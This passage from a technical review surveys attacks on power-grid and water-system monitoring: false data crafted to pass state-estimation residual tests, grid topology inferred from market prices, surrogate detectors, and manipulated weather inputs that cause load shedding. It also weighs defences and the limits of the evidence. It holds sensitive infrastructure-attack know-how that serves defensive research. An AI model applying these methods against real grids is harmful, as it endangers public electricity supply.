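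Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014), in *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation*, proved that an attacker who knows this subspace can prepare false data without knowing H. For example, readings of 50, 0 and 25 also lie on the plane, so they match a possible state of the grid and pass the residual test. The attacker still does not know H, because many matrices have the same column space, and so cannot tell which voltage angles the operator's software would compute from the readings.

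Real measurements are noisy, so they lie near the subspace and not exactly on it. Kim and colleagues separate the two through the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together:

Σ_z = H Σ_x Hᵀ + σ²I

The first term comes from changes in the state of the grid and varies only within the subspace. The second is noise, which is equally strong in every direction. The directions in which the measurements vary most therefore span the subspace, and a standard matrix decomposition finds them.

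The tests used 1,000 snapshots and the full nonlinear equations on simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses. Attacks based on the learned subspace distorted the state estimate about as much as attacks based on complete knowledge of H. In the larger grid, an attacker targeting one small corner of the network needed to observe only about 2% of the sensors. The sensors in that corner were enough to determine the local state, and choosing a suitable corner takes some knowledge of the topology and the sensors' locations.

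The simulations made learning easier than it would be in practice, because each snapshot showed an independent state of the grid. Real snapshots taken a few minutes apart are almost the same, so each new one adds little information. An attacker would also need a lot of them. Kim and colleagues put the number of state variables in a real grid on the order of 10,000, and recovering the whole subspace by this method takes more snapshots than that. Collecting one every five minutes would take about five weeks, and the subspace would change whenever operators switched a line in or out. An attack on a small part of the grid involves only a few variables and avoids most of these problems, so it is more credible than an attack that requires the whole subspace.

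Most countermeasures published at the time aimed to stop attackers from altering data. Kim and colleagues concluded that utilities should also encrypt measurements and restrict who may read them. Another option is to make old recordings useless. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) describes devices that deliberately change a line's reactance. If the reactance of the line from bus 1 to bus 3 rises by a quarter, a and b in the example fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and readings that follow the old rule no longer fit. However, changing the flow of power this way raises operating costs, and larger changes cost more.

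### What electricity prices give away

Some of the information is public. In many wholesale markets, each bus has its own price, which is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. Market operators publish these prices as often as every five minutes. If no line is full, prices are the same everywhere except for small differences due to losses. When a line reaches its limit, prices diverge in a pattern that depends on the network.

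Suppose that in the earlier three-bus grid, power costs $30 per megawatt-hour at bus 1, the line from bus 1 to bus 3 is full, and one more megawatt of capacity on that line would save $50 an hour. Of any extra power sent from bus 1 to bus 3, 60% would flow along the full line and the rest would go through bus 2. Of any extra power sent from bus 1 to bus 2, 20% would use the full line. The price is therefore $10 higher at bus 2 than at bus 1 (20% of $50) and $30 higher at bus 3 (60% of $50), so the prices at buses 1, 2 and 3 are $30, $40 and $60. The $50 figure changes with demand and generators' offers, but the price differences from bus 1 at buses 2 and 3 stay in a ratio of one to three as long as the network does not change and this is the only full line.

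Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick worked out how to go from prices back to the network. They first tried the idea on a 14-bus grid in *Grid Topology Identification using Electricity Prices* (2013) and developed it in *Online Energy Price Matrix Factorization for Power Grid Topology Tracking* (2014). Their method searches for a matrix B that describes the lines. Each entry off the diagonal is zero if two buses have no line between them, and otherwise minus one divided by the line's reactance. With reactances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the matrix for buses 2 and 3 is:

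| | Bus 2 | Bus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bus 2 | 15 | −5 |
| Bus 3 | −5 | 10 |

Multiplying this matrix by the price differences 10 and 30 gives 0 and 250. With the right matrix, the product is non-zero only at the ends of full lines, and in most markets few lines are full at once. A matrix without the line between buses 2 and 3 would give 100 and 150, with no zeros. The method looks for a matrix that has few lines and turns the published prices into mostly zeros. One full line is not enough to identify the matrix, because other matrices also produce a zero at bus 2. Prices from times when different lines are full narrow the choice.

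The 2014 test used a standard 30-bus grid with 41 lines, real demand records and invented generator offers. A simulated day gave 240 usable sets of prices. The recovered matrix resembled the true one, but Kekatos and colleagues show the two as images and do not count how many lines the method got right. In a second test, they simulated a month of prices and replaced two lines with two others on 15 January. The method promptly detected one replacement. It had wrongly shown the other new line as present before the change, and corrected itself afterwards.

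The test favoured the attacker in some respects. The simulated market set its prices with the same simplified power-flow equations that the method assumes, and the researchers tuned the method by assuming they knew the average number of lines per bus. But the test was hard in one respect, because only three lines ever reached capacity on the simulated day. The 240 sets of prices therefore varied in at most three independent ways, which gives little information about a 29-by-29 matrix. The method compensates by assuming that grids have few lines. That assumption is sound, but it doesn't help choose between two equally sparse networks.

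Other researchers use market data to infer private information. *Unsupervised Congestion Status Identification Using LMP Data* (2024) identifies congestion patterns from published prices alone. Liang and Dvorkin (2023), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets*, estimate competitors' offer prices, which might be more useful to a rival generator than to a saboteur. *Generator Cost Coefficients Inference Attack via Exploitation of Locational Marginal Prices* (2025) recovers generators' cost functions by combining public prices and output levels with a small amount of data from the targeted bus. Operators publish market data so that markets work fairly, and withholding it would hurt honest participants too.

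These methods give the attacker an approximate description of the grid, not a copy of a learning model. The attacker could use that description to simulate faults and train a surrogate. This might work best against stability-assessment models, since engineers also train those on simulations. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Kekatos and colleagues built such a surrogate, so how well one would work is an open question.

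### Watching how the operators react

Outsiders can infer a detector's decisions without seeing its output. If staff restart a server soon after suspicious traffic, an observer can guess that the detector raised an alarm. Sánchez Collado used this idea in an experiment on a detector for S7, a Siemens protocol for communicating with industrial controllers.

The detector looks for replay attacks, in which someone records genuine messages and sends them again later. It divides the traffic into one-minute windows and computes over 200 features for each, including the number of packets, their average length and how often various byte patterns appear at the end of a packet. The dataset had 773 normal windows and 1,284 that contained replay attacks. Sánchez Collado trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and kept 30% of the windows for testing. The random forest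 labelled 98.86% of the test windows correctly.

The imagined attacker has access to the connection between a solar panel's controller and the station that supervises it. This grey-box attacker knows from an insider how the detector computes its features but has no access to the model. They watch normal traffic, replay harmless messages and label each window of traffic by whether an incident response follows. They then train a small neural network on the labelled windows as a surrogate for the detector. The dissertation simulated the labelling without real operators.

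Next, the attacker uses three explanation methods (SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation) to estimate how much each feature contributes to the surrogate's output. The attacker gives each feature points for its rank under each method, then adds them up. The number of packets per minute scored highest. The second-highest feature reflected a routine read operation with little bearing on security. The detector had presumably learned to associate it with attacks, or with their absence, because of a coincidence in the training data.

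In the last step, the attacker adds harmless messages of this kind while the utility is collecting data. Sánchez Collado limited the increase to 5% of the original value and left windows without any S7 traffic alone. The table gives the accuracy of the random forest and of an ensemble in which it votes with two other models:

| Increase | Random forest | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.86% | 98.38% |
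| 1% | 92.39% | 93.85% |
| 2% | 86.89% | 86.73% |
| 3% | 70.06% | 72.81% |
| 4% | 68.44% | 68.28% |
| 5% | 68.44% | 68.44% |

The accuracy of 68.44% makes the damage look smaller than it is, because 1,284 of the 2,057 windows contain attacks and a detector that always answered "attack" would be right about 62% of the time. The clean detector beat that baseline by about 36 percentage points, and the damaged one by only six. On a test set of roughly 618 windows, errors rose from about seven to 195.

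Accuracy does not show whether the 195 errors were missed attacks or false alarms. The dissertation describes the result as a decrease in the detection of replay attacks, but the errors could also be mostly false alarms, since the test set would have contained around 230 normal windows. Missed attacks would make this an integrity violation, while nearly 200 false alarms could amount to an availability violation. The method is also unclear, because the dissertation mostly describes the attack as poisoning but introduces its threat model as evasion. The two would call for different defences.

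The experiment is weak evidence of model extraction. The paper gives no fidelity score, so readers can't tell how often the surrogate agreed with the detector. The fall in accuracy measures the harm from the added messages, and a poor copy could have picked out the same feature. A comparison with randomly chosen features would have helped to show what the surrogate contributed, but the paper doesn't include one.

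Knowing the features also gives the attacker a big advantage. The same dissertation presents a second detector for S7 traffic that uses quite different inputs, including log entries, battery charging power and the temperature of solar cells. An attacker who guessed the wrong design would train a surrogate on the wrong inputs and might learn nothing useful about the target.

The labels are the least realistic part. Operators may respond an hour late, restart a server for routine maintenance or investigate an alarm without doing anything visible. If only one alarm in five led to a visible response, the attacker would label four-fifths of the alarm windows as normal. The attacker would also have to cause alarms to collect examples of them. The detector's data contains 1,284 attack windows, and even a tenth as many server restarts would surely prompt a substation's operators to investigate. The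 idea remains plausible for an attacker who has months and a few clear reactions to learn from, but the experiment did not test those conditions.

### What a copy is worth

A stolen or closely copied model may reveal trade secrets. Sánchez Collado mentions biases in the training data and proprietary feature engineering, which is the vendor's choice of what to compute from raw traffic. A surrogate built from public data or observed reactions reveals much less, because the attacker had to choose its features or already know them.

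A surrogate is mainly useful to attackers because it lets them practise the attack in private. How useful that practice is depends on the transfer rate, which is the share of inputs misleading the surrogate that also mislead the target.

Grid researchers have observed transfer in several kinds of model. An early example is *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018), in which crafted signals misled a black-box classifier of power-quality problems. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a substitute network for the same task and used it to compute both a separate distortion for each waveform and a universal distortion that could be added to almost any waveform. The universal distortion transferred more often, probably because the waveform-specific method makes the smallest change that crosses the substitute's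 boundary between two labels, and the target's boundary may lie slightly further away. A universal distortion is also more practical because the attacker can prepare it before seeing the next waveform.

Transfer can also protect people's privacy. *Preventing Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Privacy Invasion* (2024) alters smart-meter readings to hide which appliances a household is using. The researchers prepared the alterations on one appliance-recognition model and tested them on four others. For a refrigerator, nearly all the error measures rose substantially.

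Attacks transfer less well between models that differ. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor trained a pool of detectors on different datasets so that false measurements designed to evade one would be less likely to evade the rest. In simulations, the pool detected such attacks with an accuracy of up to 94.2%, and more than 99% when the operator also changed line reactances. These figures measure the accuracy of the whole pool, not the rate of transfer between two models, but they suggest that a surrogate resembling one detector is a poor guide to a varied pool.

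The largest comparison comes from outside the grid. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 surrogate-target pairings of 60 detectors of faked images for each attack method. Attacks transferred better when surrogate and target shared an architecture or training data, and which of these mattered more depended on the attack. A detector that mostly resisted attacks built on one surrogate could still be vulnerable to attacks built on another, so utilities that test their own models should use several different surrogates.

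The same finding is a reason to doubt the transfer results in the grid studies that Sánchez and colleagues surveyed, since those studies assume that the attacker has data similar to the target's. If shared data raises transfer, attacks would probably transfer less well than those studies report to a substation whose traffic no outsider has recorded. The assumption of similar data is more reasonable for load forecasters.

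A fairly high transfer rate may also be too low for a whole intrusion. Suppose that 40% of disguised messages get past the real detector and an intrusion needs ten of them. If each message succeeded or failed independently, all ten would get through about once in 10,000 attempts. In practice the outcomes are probably linked, since messages with the same disguise may well all pass or all fail. The attacker would then have a much better chance of success, but could only find out whether the disguise worked by trying it on the real system.

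## False measurements that pass the grid's consistency checks

The grid's standard check on its measurements is a published formula, so an attacker with the right information about the grid can work out beforehand which false readings will pass. Operators will then go on relying on a wrong picture of the grid. An attacker who disguises network traffic has less certainty, because they have to guess how a detector will respond.

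### How state estimation exposes a bad meter

State estimation works because a grid has more meters than it strictly needs. The linear model described earlier, z = Hx + e, has m readings and n unknown voltage angles. The software chooses the angles that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted readings, and gives accurate meters more weight. The answer is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

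where W is a diagonal matrix holding 1/σ² for each meter, and σ is the standard deviation of that meter's noise. The differences that remain, r = z − Hx̂, are called the residual. The residual test scales each one by its meter's noise and adds up the squares:

J = Σ (rᵢ/σᵢ)²

If the noise follows a normal distribution, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Operators can therefore choose a threshold that J exceeds, for example, only one time in 20 when no readings have been falsified.

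A small example has two buses with angles of 0.20 and 0.10 radians. Two meters report these angles, and a third measures the power on the line between the buses. In the linear model, this power equals the difference between the angles if the line's reactance is 1.

| | First angle | Second angle | Difference | Estimated angles | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.200 and 0.100 | 0 |
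| First reading altered | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.233 and 0.117 | 0.029 |
| First and third altered | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.250 and 0.100 | 0 |

If the attacker changes only the first reading, the estimate spreads the contradiction evenly across the meters, and each reading ends up about 0.017 away from its predicted value. With noise of 0.005 per meter, J is 33, which is above the one-in-20 threshold of 3.84, so the test raises an alarm. If the attacker also changes the third reading, the contradiction disappears, and the operator sees a first angle of 0.25 with no sign that it is false.

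### Why the test cannot see some false data

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that the same trick works in any grid that uses the linear model. The attacker chooses an error c to put into the estimated state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

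z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. In the example, c is (0.05, 0) and Hc is (0.05, 0, 0.05), the change in the last row of the table. The real noise stays in the readings, so J has the same value as before the attack.

The false readings are those the meters would report if the grid were in state x + c. A test that only compares one moment's readings with the grid's equations therefore cannot distinguish them from genuine readings of that state, however strict its threshold. Engineers already knew that the residual test could miss certain errors in the grid model, but they had not studied how an attacker could exploit this weakness.

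False data that passes the consistency checks does not always cause harm. Liu and colleagues point out that the damage depends on how the control room uses the estimate, and that experienced operators may notice something odd.

### How many meters the attacker needs

An attacker who controls only some of the meters needs an error c for which Hc is zero at all the others. In the example, the attacker must control at least two of the three meters, and any two will do. In general, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find such an error. In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) show that far fewer meters are usually enough if the attacker can choose which ones.

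The tests used standard grids with 9 to 300 buses. In every grid, an attacker could create some undetected error by altering four meters. Each bus connects to only a few others, so changing one angle affects only a few readings. The largest grid had 1,122 meters, and an attacker had to alter at most 27 of them to put a chosen error into any one angle. Choosing the errors in ten angles at once required altering 60 to 140 meters.

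Meters picked at random are much less useful. With 30% of the meters, the attacker could construct undetectable false data in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and 10% on the 118-bus grid. Many of the useful meters are inside guarded substations, so even four may be hard to reach.

*Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (Pan, Teixeira and colleagues, 2017) shows that attackers can succeed with fewer resources by blocking some readings and falsifying others than by falsifying readings alone. In the three-meter example, an attacker who blocks the third reading can set the first to any value, because two readings for two unknowns are always consistent. Blocking a message is usually easier than forging one, although operators may notice that a meter has stopped reporting.

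Attackers can also exploit the test's tolerance for noise. If they raise only the first reading, from 0.200 to 0.215, J is 3.0 and the test raises no alarm as long as the real noise adds little. This moves the estimate of the first angle by 0.01. Liu and colleagues proved that the error an attacker can cause this way has an upper limit, unlike the error from a full false data injection.

The attacker must also know H, or at least its column space, which Kim and colleagues showed how to learn from recorded measurements. The attacker must update this knowledge as lines go in and out of service.

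### Learned detectors as a second check

A false state can satisfy the grid's equations and still be unlikely. For example, demand in one town might appear to double within minutes while demand in the surrounding towns stays the same. A detector that has learned from past measurements can flag this, so researchers have proposed adding learned detectors alongside the residual test.

Learned detectors do well on large changes. *PowerFDNet* (2022) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99.7% on one simulated grid and 99.5% on another. The false data in that test changed the power at the targeted bus by more than half. Such a change is much easier to detect than one of a few per cent, and an attacker who knows that a learned detector is in use has good reason to make only small changes.

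Detectors improve when they also receive the results of physical checks. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) compared ten detectors on a simulated 300-bus grid. One of them, a neural network that follows the layout of the grid, missed 90% of random changes to the power readings. A network of the same type missed 5% when it also received measures of how well the readings fit the power-flow equations.

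The residual test and the learned detectors catch different attacks. One attack in the comparison replaces whole sets of readings with ones generated by a neural network. When the attacker controlled every sensor, the false readings passed the residual test 96% of the time but evaded the learned detectors only 12% of the time.

### Misleading both checks at once

The usual way to evade a neural network is to compute how its output depends on each input, then change every input slightly in the direction that makes "attack" a less likely output. In a grid, changes made this way are inconsistent with each other, so the residual test detects them. The attacker can avoid this by searching for a false state instead of false readings. Any change ζ to the state produces a change Hζ to the readings that leaves the residual unchanged, so the attacker only has to find a ζ for which the learned detector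 classifies the readings as normal.

In the three-meter example, a detector might have learned that the two angles almost never differ by more than 0.13, so it would flag the readings 0.25, 0.10 and 0.15. If the attacker keeps the first angle at 0.25 but raises the second to 0.13, the readings become 0.25, 0.13 and 0.12. The residual is still zero and the difference is now within the usual range, but the attacker has to control all three meters.

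Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, put the physical equations into the search itself. At each step some of the controlled readings move freely and the equations determine the rest. The test used a simulated 39-bus grid, and the detector saw the flow on each of 46 lines. It labelled 98.3% of ordinary test data correctly. The attackers controlled 10, 13 or 15 readings, and those without access to the detector trained their own on similar data. The table gives the share of false measurements that the detector still caught:

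| What the attacker knows | 10 readings | 13 readings | 15 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector and all readings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The detector and the controlled readings | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| All readings, but not the detector | 21.1% | 48.9% | 30.0% |
| Only the controlled readings | 14.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% |

Attackers without the detector did better when they could not see the other readings. They had to find a change that worked for many possible values of those readings, which is probably why it transferred better, as with the universal waveform distortions described earlier. Finding the change took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds, well within the two to four seconds that control rooms typically leave between measurements. All of these attackers knew the linear equations that connect their readings, which is the hardest assumption for an outsider to meet.

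In *LESSON*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2024) searched directly over the state variables to fool a detector that also identifies which meters are false. The hardest version of the attack required the estimate to contain exactly the error the attacker wanted and the detector to label every meter normal. It succeeded in all trials on a 118-bus grid and in more than 60% on grids with 14 and 30 buses when the intended errors were small. Larger errors were harder to hide. The bigger grid was probably easier to attack because it has more angles for the attacker to adjust.

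Tian and colleagues assumed what they describe as a worst case, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the grid and the detector and controls any extra meters needed to disguise the attack. They also let the search move each angle by up to one radian, about 57 degrees. If the angle across a line were that large, the linear model would overstate the flow by about 19%, so some of the successful attacks might fail against a more accurate model.

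### Real grids use alternating current

In an alternating-current grid, the flow on a line depends on the sine of the angle difference and on the voltages at both ends. The measurement equation is z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear. The undetectable change becomes

a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂)

The false data depend on the present state x̂ as well as on the network, so an attacker has to know the current voltages and angles around the target and recompute the false data as they change.

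An attacker who uses the linear formula anyway can introduce small errors without being detected. If the third meter in the example reports the sine of the difference, raising the first angle by 0.05 leaves a mismatch of 0.0004. Raising it by 0.50 leaves a mismatch of 0.035, which is seven times the meters' noise, and the residual test detects it. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that, for this reason, their attack might have limited impact on large grids.

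Attackers who stay in one area need to know less about the grid. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), the attacker solves the alternating-current equations for false states inside a chosen zone and keeps everything outside it the same. In a stricter version, the attacker also matches the residuals to their normal values.

Islam and colleagues describe the most realistic attack of this group. Their attacker has only past and present readings from the sensors they control. The attacker uses these to fit two linear relationships, one between angles and ordinary (active) power and the other between voltages and reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage. A neural network then generates changes to the readings that roughly follow both relationships. A second network learns to tell the altered readings from real ones, which trains the first to make them look normal.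 The operator has sensors at 87 of the 300 buses and runs the full nonlinear estimate.

| Sensor locations controlled | 9 | 26 | 52 | 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaded the learned detectors (average of ten) | 82% | 88% | 89% | 78% |
| Passed the residual test | 82% | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Error in estimated demand, as a share of total demand | 16% | 20% | 23% | 31% |

The third row adds up the errors at every bus, whether too high or too low. Most of these errors cancel out, so the error in total demand averaged only about 15 megawatts in either direction. The operator would see roughly the right amount of demand in the wrong places, which could hide an overloaded line. Islam and colleagues did not simulate how the operator would respond.

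These results are strong, because the detectors missed most of the attack even though they had trained on examples of it. Even the best of the ten, which used physical checks, missed 74%. However, the nine locations have many more than nine meters, since each reports voltages, injections and flows on several lines. The false readings also fail the residual test about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for genuine readings. If the grid's state is estimated hourly, that means about four alarms a day instead of one, and an operator who kept count would soon become suspicious.

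Readings generated by neural networks may also contain too little noise, and *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tests for this. In a grid with 500 more readings than unknowns, J should be around 500, so a value of 50 would be as suspicious as 5,000. A minimum threshold for J would catch such low values, but not an attacker who adds Hc to real readings, which preserves their noise, or one who deliberately matches the normal residuals.

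### Hiding an attack on a water system

In water systems, the operator has no complete set of equations to check sensor readings against. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks on detectors that learn to reproduce normal readings. If a detector reproduces the current readings poorly, they do not fit the patterns of normal operation, and it raises an alarm. The attacker is already disrupting pumps or valves and alters the readings to hide the disruption.

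The researchers compared three ways of hiding it. A replay attack sends old, normal readings. An optimised attack uses full knowledge of the detector to adjust readings until the alarm stops. A learned attack knows nothing about the detector's internals, and uses the attacker's own neural network to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. The table gives the detector's recall on a simulated network with 43 sensors and on a real testbed in Singapore with 82:

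| Concealment | Simulated network | Testbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| Optimised, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Learned, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay, one controller's sensors | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Optimised, one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Learned, one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replay is the simplest method and works best when the attacker controls every sensor. Otherwise, the old readings can contradict live ones from the remaining sensors. Replay can still reduce detection with partial control. On the simulated network, replaying one controller's sensors cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36. This result shows that Erba and colleagues are too general when they say that replay raises more alarms than it prevents unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors.

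On the testbed, only 16 hours of recorded readings were enough for the learned attack to bring the detector's recall down to 0.24 when the attacker controlled all the sensors. In a live trial on the same testbed, the researchers caused five disturbances. The detector caught four of them when the readings were unaltered, and none when the readings were changed to hide the disturbances. The researchers simulated these changes instead of breaking into the network.

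Li and colleagues later tried the learned attack on their 39-bus grid. It evaded the learned detector every time, but more than 90% of its readings violated the grid's equations, so the residual test would have removed them. A network trained on normal data learns the physics only approximately. That may be enough to attack a water system without exact equations, but a grid operator also has the residual test, which catches small contradictions.

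Water systems do have some simple rules. In another testbed, the flow at one meter can never exceed the flow at a meter upstream. Li and colleagues built these rules into their search and cut detection to between 1% and 2%, even for an attacker who knew only the controlled flow meters. The method from Erba and colleagues left detection at 85% to 88%. The comparison is a little unfair, because that method targets detectors that reproduce readings, and the detector tested here was an ordinary classifier. The "attacks" the classifier had learned to recognise were normal readings with random noise added, so these detection rates are weak evidence about real intrusions.

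### Protecting meters and changing lines

An operator can rule out undetectable false data in the linear model by protecting enough readings to determine every angle on their own. No error c can then leave all the protected readings unchanged. This requires protecting at least n meters in the right locations. In the three-meter example, two protected meters are enough, since the attacker can then alter only one. In the 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, the operator would have to protect about 300, or roughly a quarter.

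Protecting fewer meters than that still helps if the operator chooses them well. Securing one meter in each of the easiest four-meter combinations forces the attacker to find a larger set. Protection has to cover the whole path from the instrument to the software. Cryptographic authentication stops an attacker from altering a reading on the network, but an intruder on the computer that runs the estimate can still change it after the check. Erba and colleagues make the same point about water systems, and add that authenticating every sensor would burden normal operations.

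The other approach is to change H with the devices described earlier that alter a line's reactance. An attack computed from the old matrix is certain to stay hidden only if the same change to the readings also fits the new one. How well this defense works depends on how much the reactance changes. Suppose the operator in the three-meter example raises the line's reactance from 1 to 1.25 and the angles stay the same. The true flow falls to 0.08. An attacker who still adds 0.05 to the first and third readings produces 0.25, 0.10 and 0.13, but the flow should now be 0.12. That mismatch gives a J of 1.8, which is below the threshold of 3.84, so the attack goes undetected. If the reactance rises to 1.5, J is 5.9 and the check catches the attack. Larger changes cost more, so the operator has to spend more to detect attacks reliably.

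Changing line reactances would not stop every attack. False data that raises the voltage angles at both ends of a line by the same amount leaves the flow between them unchanged, whatever the line's reactance. Operators would therefore have to alter enough lines to affect every error they care about. They would also have to make the changes faster than an attacker can collect data, because an attacker who keeps recording measurements can learn the new relationships. Islam and colleagues kept their simulated network fixed for the whole year, and nobody yet knows how well their attack would survive such changes.

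## Wrong forecasts, diagnoses and control decisions from altered inputs

An attacker who falsifies grid measurements has to satisfy equations that the operator also knows. The attacker has more freedom with many learning models, because their inputs, such as a weather forecast or the length of a network message, don't have to satisfy such equations. An evasion attack requires an input change that is small enough to go unnoticed but has a large effect on the output. According to Zhang and colleagues, the limit on the size of the change is stricter in a grid than in image recognition, because the altered input has to get past the operator and any detectors already installed.

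### How small changes add up

The simplest model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective change raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. It moves the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

In the earlier detector with weights 2 and −1, a limit of 0.1 therefore allows a shift of 0.3 in the score. With more inputs, the shift can be large even if each change is tiny. A recorded waveform might have 640 samples, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing every sample by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by 0.32. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.013. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary sensor noise and still fail under attack.

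A neural network has no single weight for each input, but the gradient of its output plays the same role. The gradient shows how fast the output rises or falls as each input changes. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by ε in the direction the gradient indicates:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇f(x))

The gradient describes the model's behavior only close to the current input, so one big step can overshoot. Suppose a model's demand forecast is lowest at 65°F. The forecast rises by 100 megawatts for each degree above that, because of air conditioning, and by 80 megawatts for each degree below, because of heating. The true temperature is 66°F and the attacker wants a low forecast. The gradient at 66°F shows that lowering the temperature reduces the forecast, but a single step of 4°F leads to 62°F and raises the forecast by 140 megawatts. An attacker who takes small steps and recomputes the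 gradient each time would stop near 65°F. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent both work this way.

Other methods try to change as little as possible. DeepFool looks for the shortest way across the boundary between two labels. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack changes only the few inputs with the most influence, which takes more computation than the fast gradient sign method, as Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025), in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, point out. Attackers who cannot compute the gradient can estimate it from queries, as in the black-box attack on forecasters described earlier. For a small change h in one input, the estimate is

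(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

If they cannot query the model either, they can compute the gradient on a surrogate and hope that the attack transfers.

### Altered weather in a load forecast

Load forecasters rely on weather forecasts that mostly come from outside services. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who alters only the temperatures. They trained three neural networks to forecast Swiss demand a day ahead, using hourly records from January 2015 to May 2017 and weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel. The attacker did not know the networks' parameters and could not change any temperature by more than 4°F. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand:

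| Forecasting network | Unaltered weather | Attack through a surrogate | Attack through repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Attacks built with the surrogate worked almost as well as attacks that queried the target, but the surrogate was trained on the same data as the target. Chen, Tan and Zhang acknowledge that a surrogate trained on other data could be less effective.

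Changing the temperature inputs by at most 1°F moved the forecast of Swiss demand by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, although demand was only 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts. A real one-degree change in the weather is unlikely to shift a country's demand by 5% or more. The networks were accurate on ordinary days and had low error on test data, even though they had not learned a realistic response to temperature.

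An operator would see a believable temperature curve and a forecast that is perhaps 10% too low. The operator could compare temperatures from two weather services, but these can differ by a few degrees even without an attack. Limiting how much the forecast can change per degree might work better, because the attack exploits model responses to temperature that no real grid shows. Comparing the forecast with demand on similar recent days also helps, except when the weather changes suddenly.

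The error could also start further upstream, in the weather forecasts a utility receives. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) subtly changes the measurements that go into GenCast, a weather model from Google, to create false forecasts of heat waves, hurricanes or heavy rain in chosen places. In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues also steered a learned weather forecast towards chosen targets by slightly altering its starting conditions. After such an attack, a utility would receive wrong temperatures from a genuine supplier. A second supplier's forecast might not reveal the error if it came from a similar model using the same measurements.

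### From a low forecast to lost load

Operators decide a day ahead which generators to start. The scheduled capacity has to cover forecast demand plus a reserve, which Chen, Tan and Zhang set at 3%. On the day, the scheduled generators share the actual demand at the lowest cost. If they cannot meet it, the operator has to disconnect some customers (load shedding).

Suppose demand will reach 9,000 megawatts but an attacker lowers the forecast to 8,000. With a 240-megawatt reserve, the operator will think 8,240 megawatts of capacity is enough. If the operator schedules only that much, supply will fall 760 megawatts short. In one simulated case, a false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and midday demand exceeded the capacity of the other generators.

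Chen, Tan and Zhang simulated ten weeks of operation with seven generators and temperature changes of up to 4°F. An attacker using a surrogate caused load shedding on 19 of 70 days, and one using queries caused it on 22. On 60 to 63 days, the scheduled generators could not raise their output as fast as demand rose. The paper's table has no comparison with unaltered forecasts, so some of these ramping failures might have happened anyway.

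When the attacker raised the forecasts instead, the extra cost on some days was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. That increase is roughly a sixth to a fifth of a normal day's total cost.

A follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), included the power line limits that the first simulation had ignored and gave each part of a 14-bus grid its own forecast. An attacker who knew the grid's layout looked for lines and generators near their limits and altered the forecasts close to them. Altering temperatures by up to 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Altering the forecast at a single location was enough on more than 40 days. Unaltered forecasts never caused load shedding, which makes this comparison more convincing than the first.

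Still, both simulations gave the operator few ways to recover, because only generators scheduled the day before could run. Real operators revise their forecasts during the day, start fast generators and buy power from neighbouring grids. The results are good evidence that a false forecast can use up the safety margin, but they probably exaggerate how often customers would lose power.

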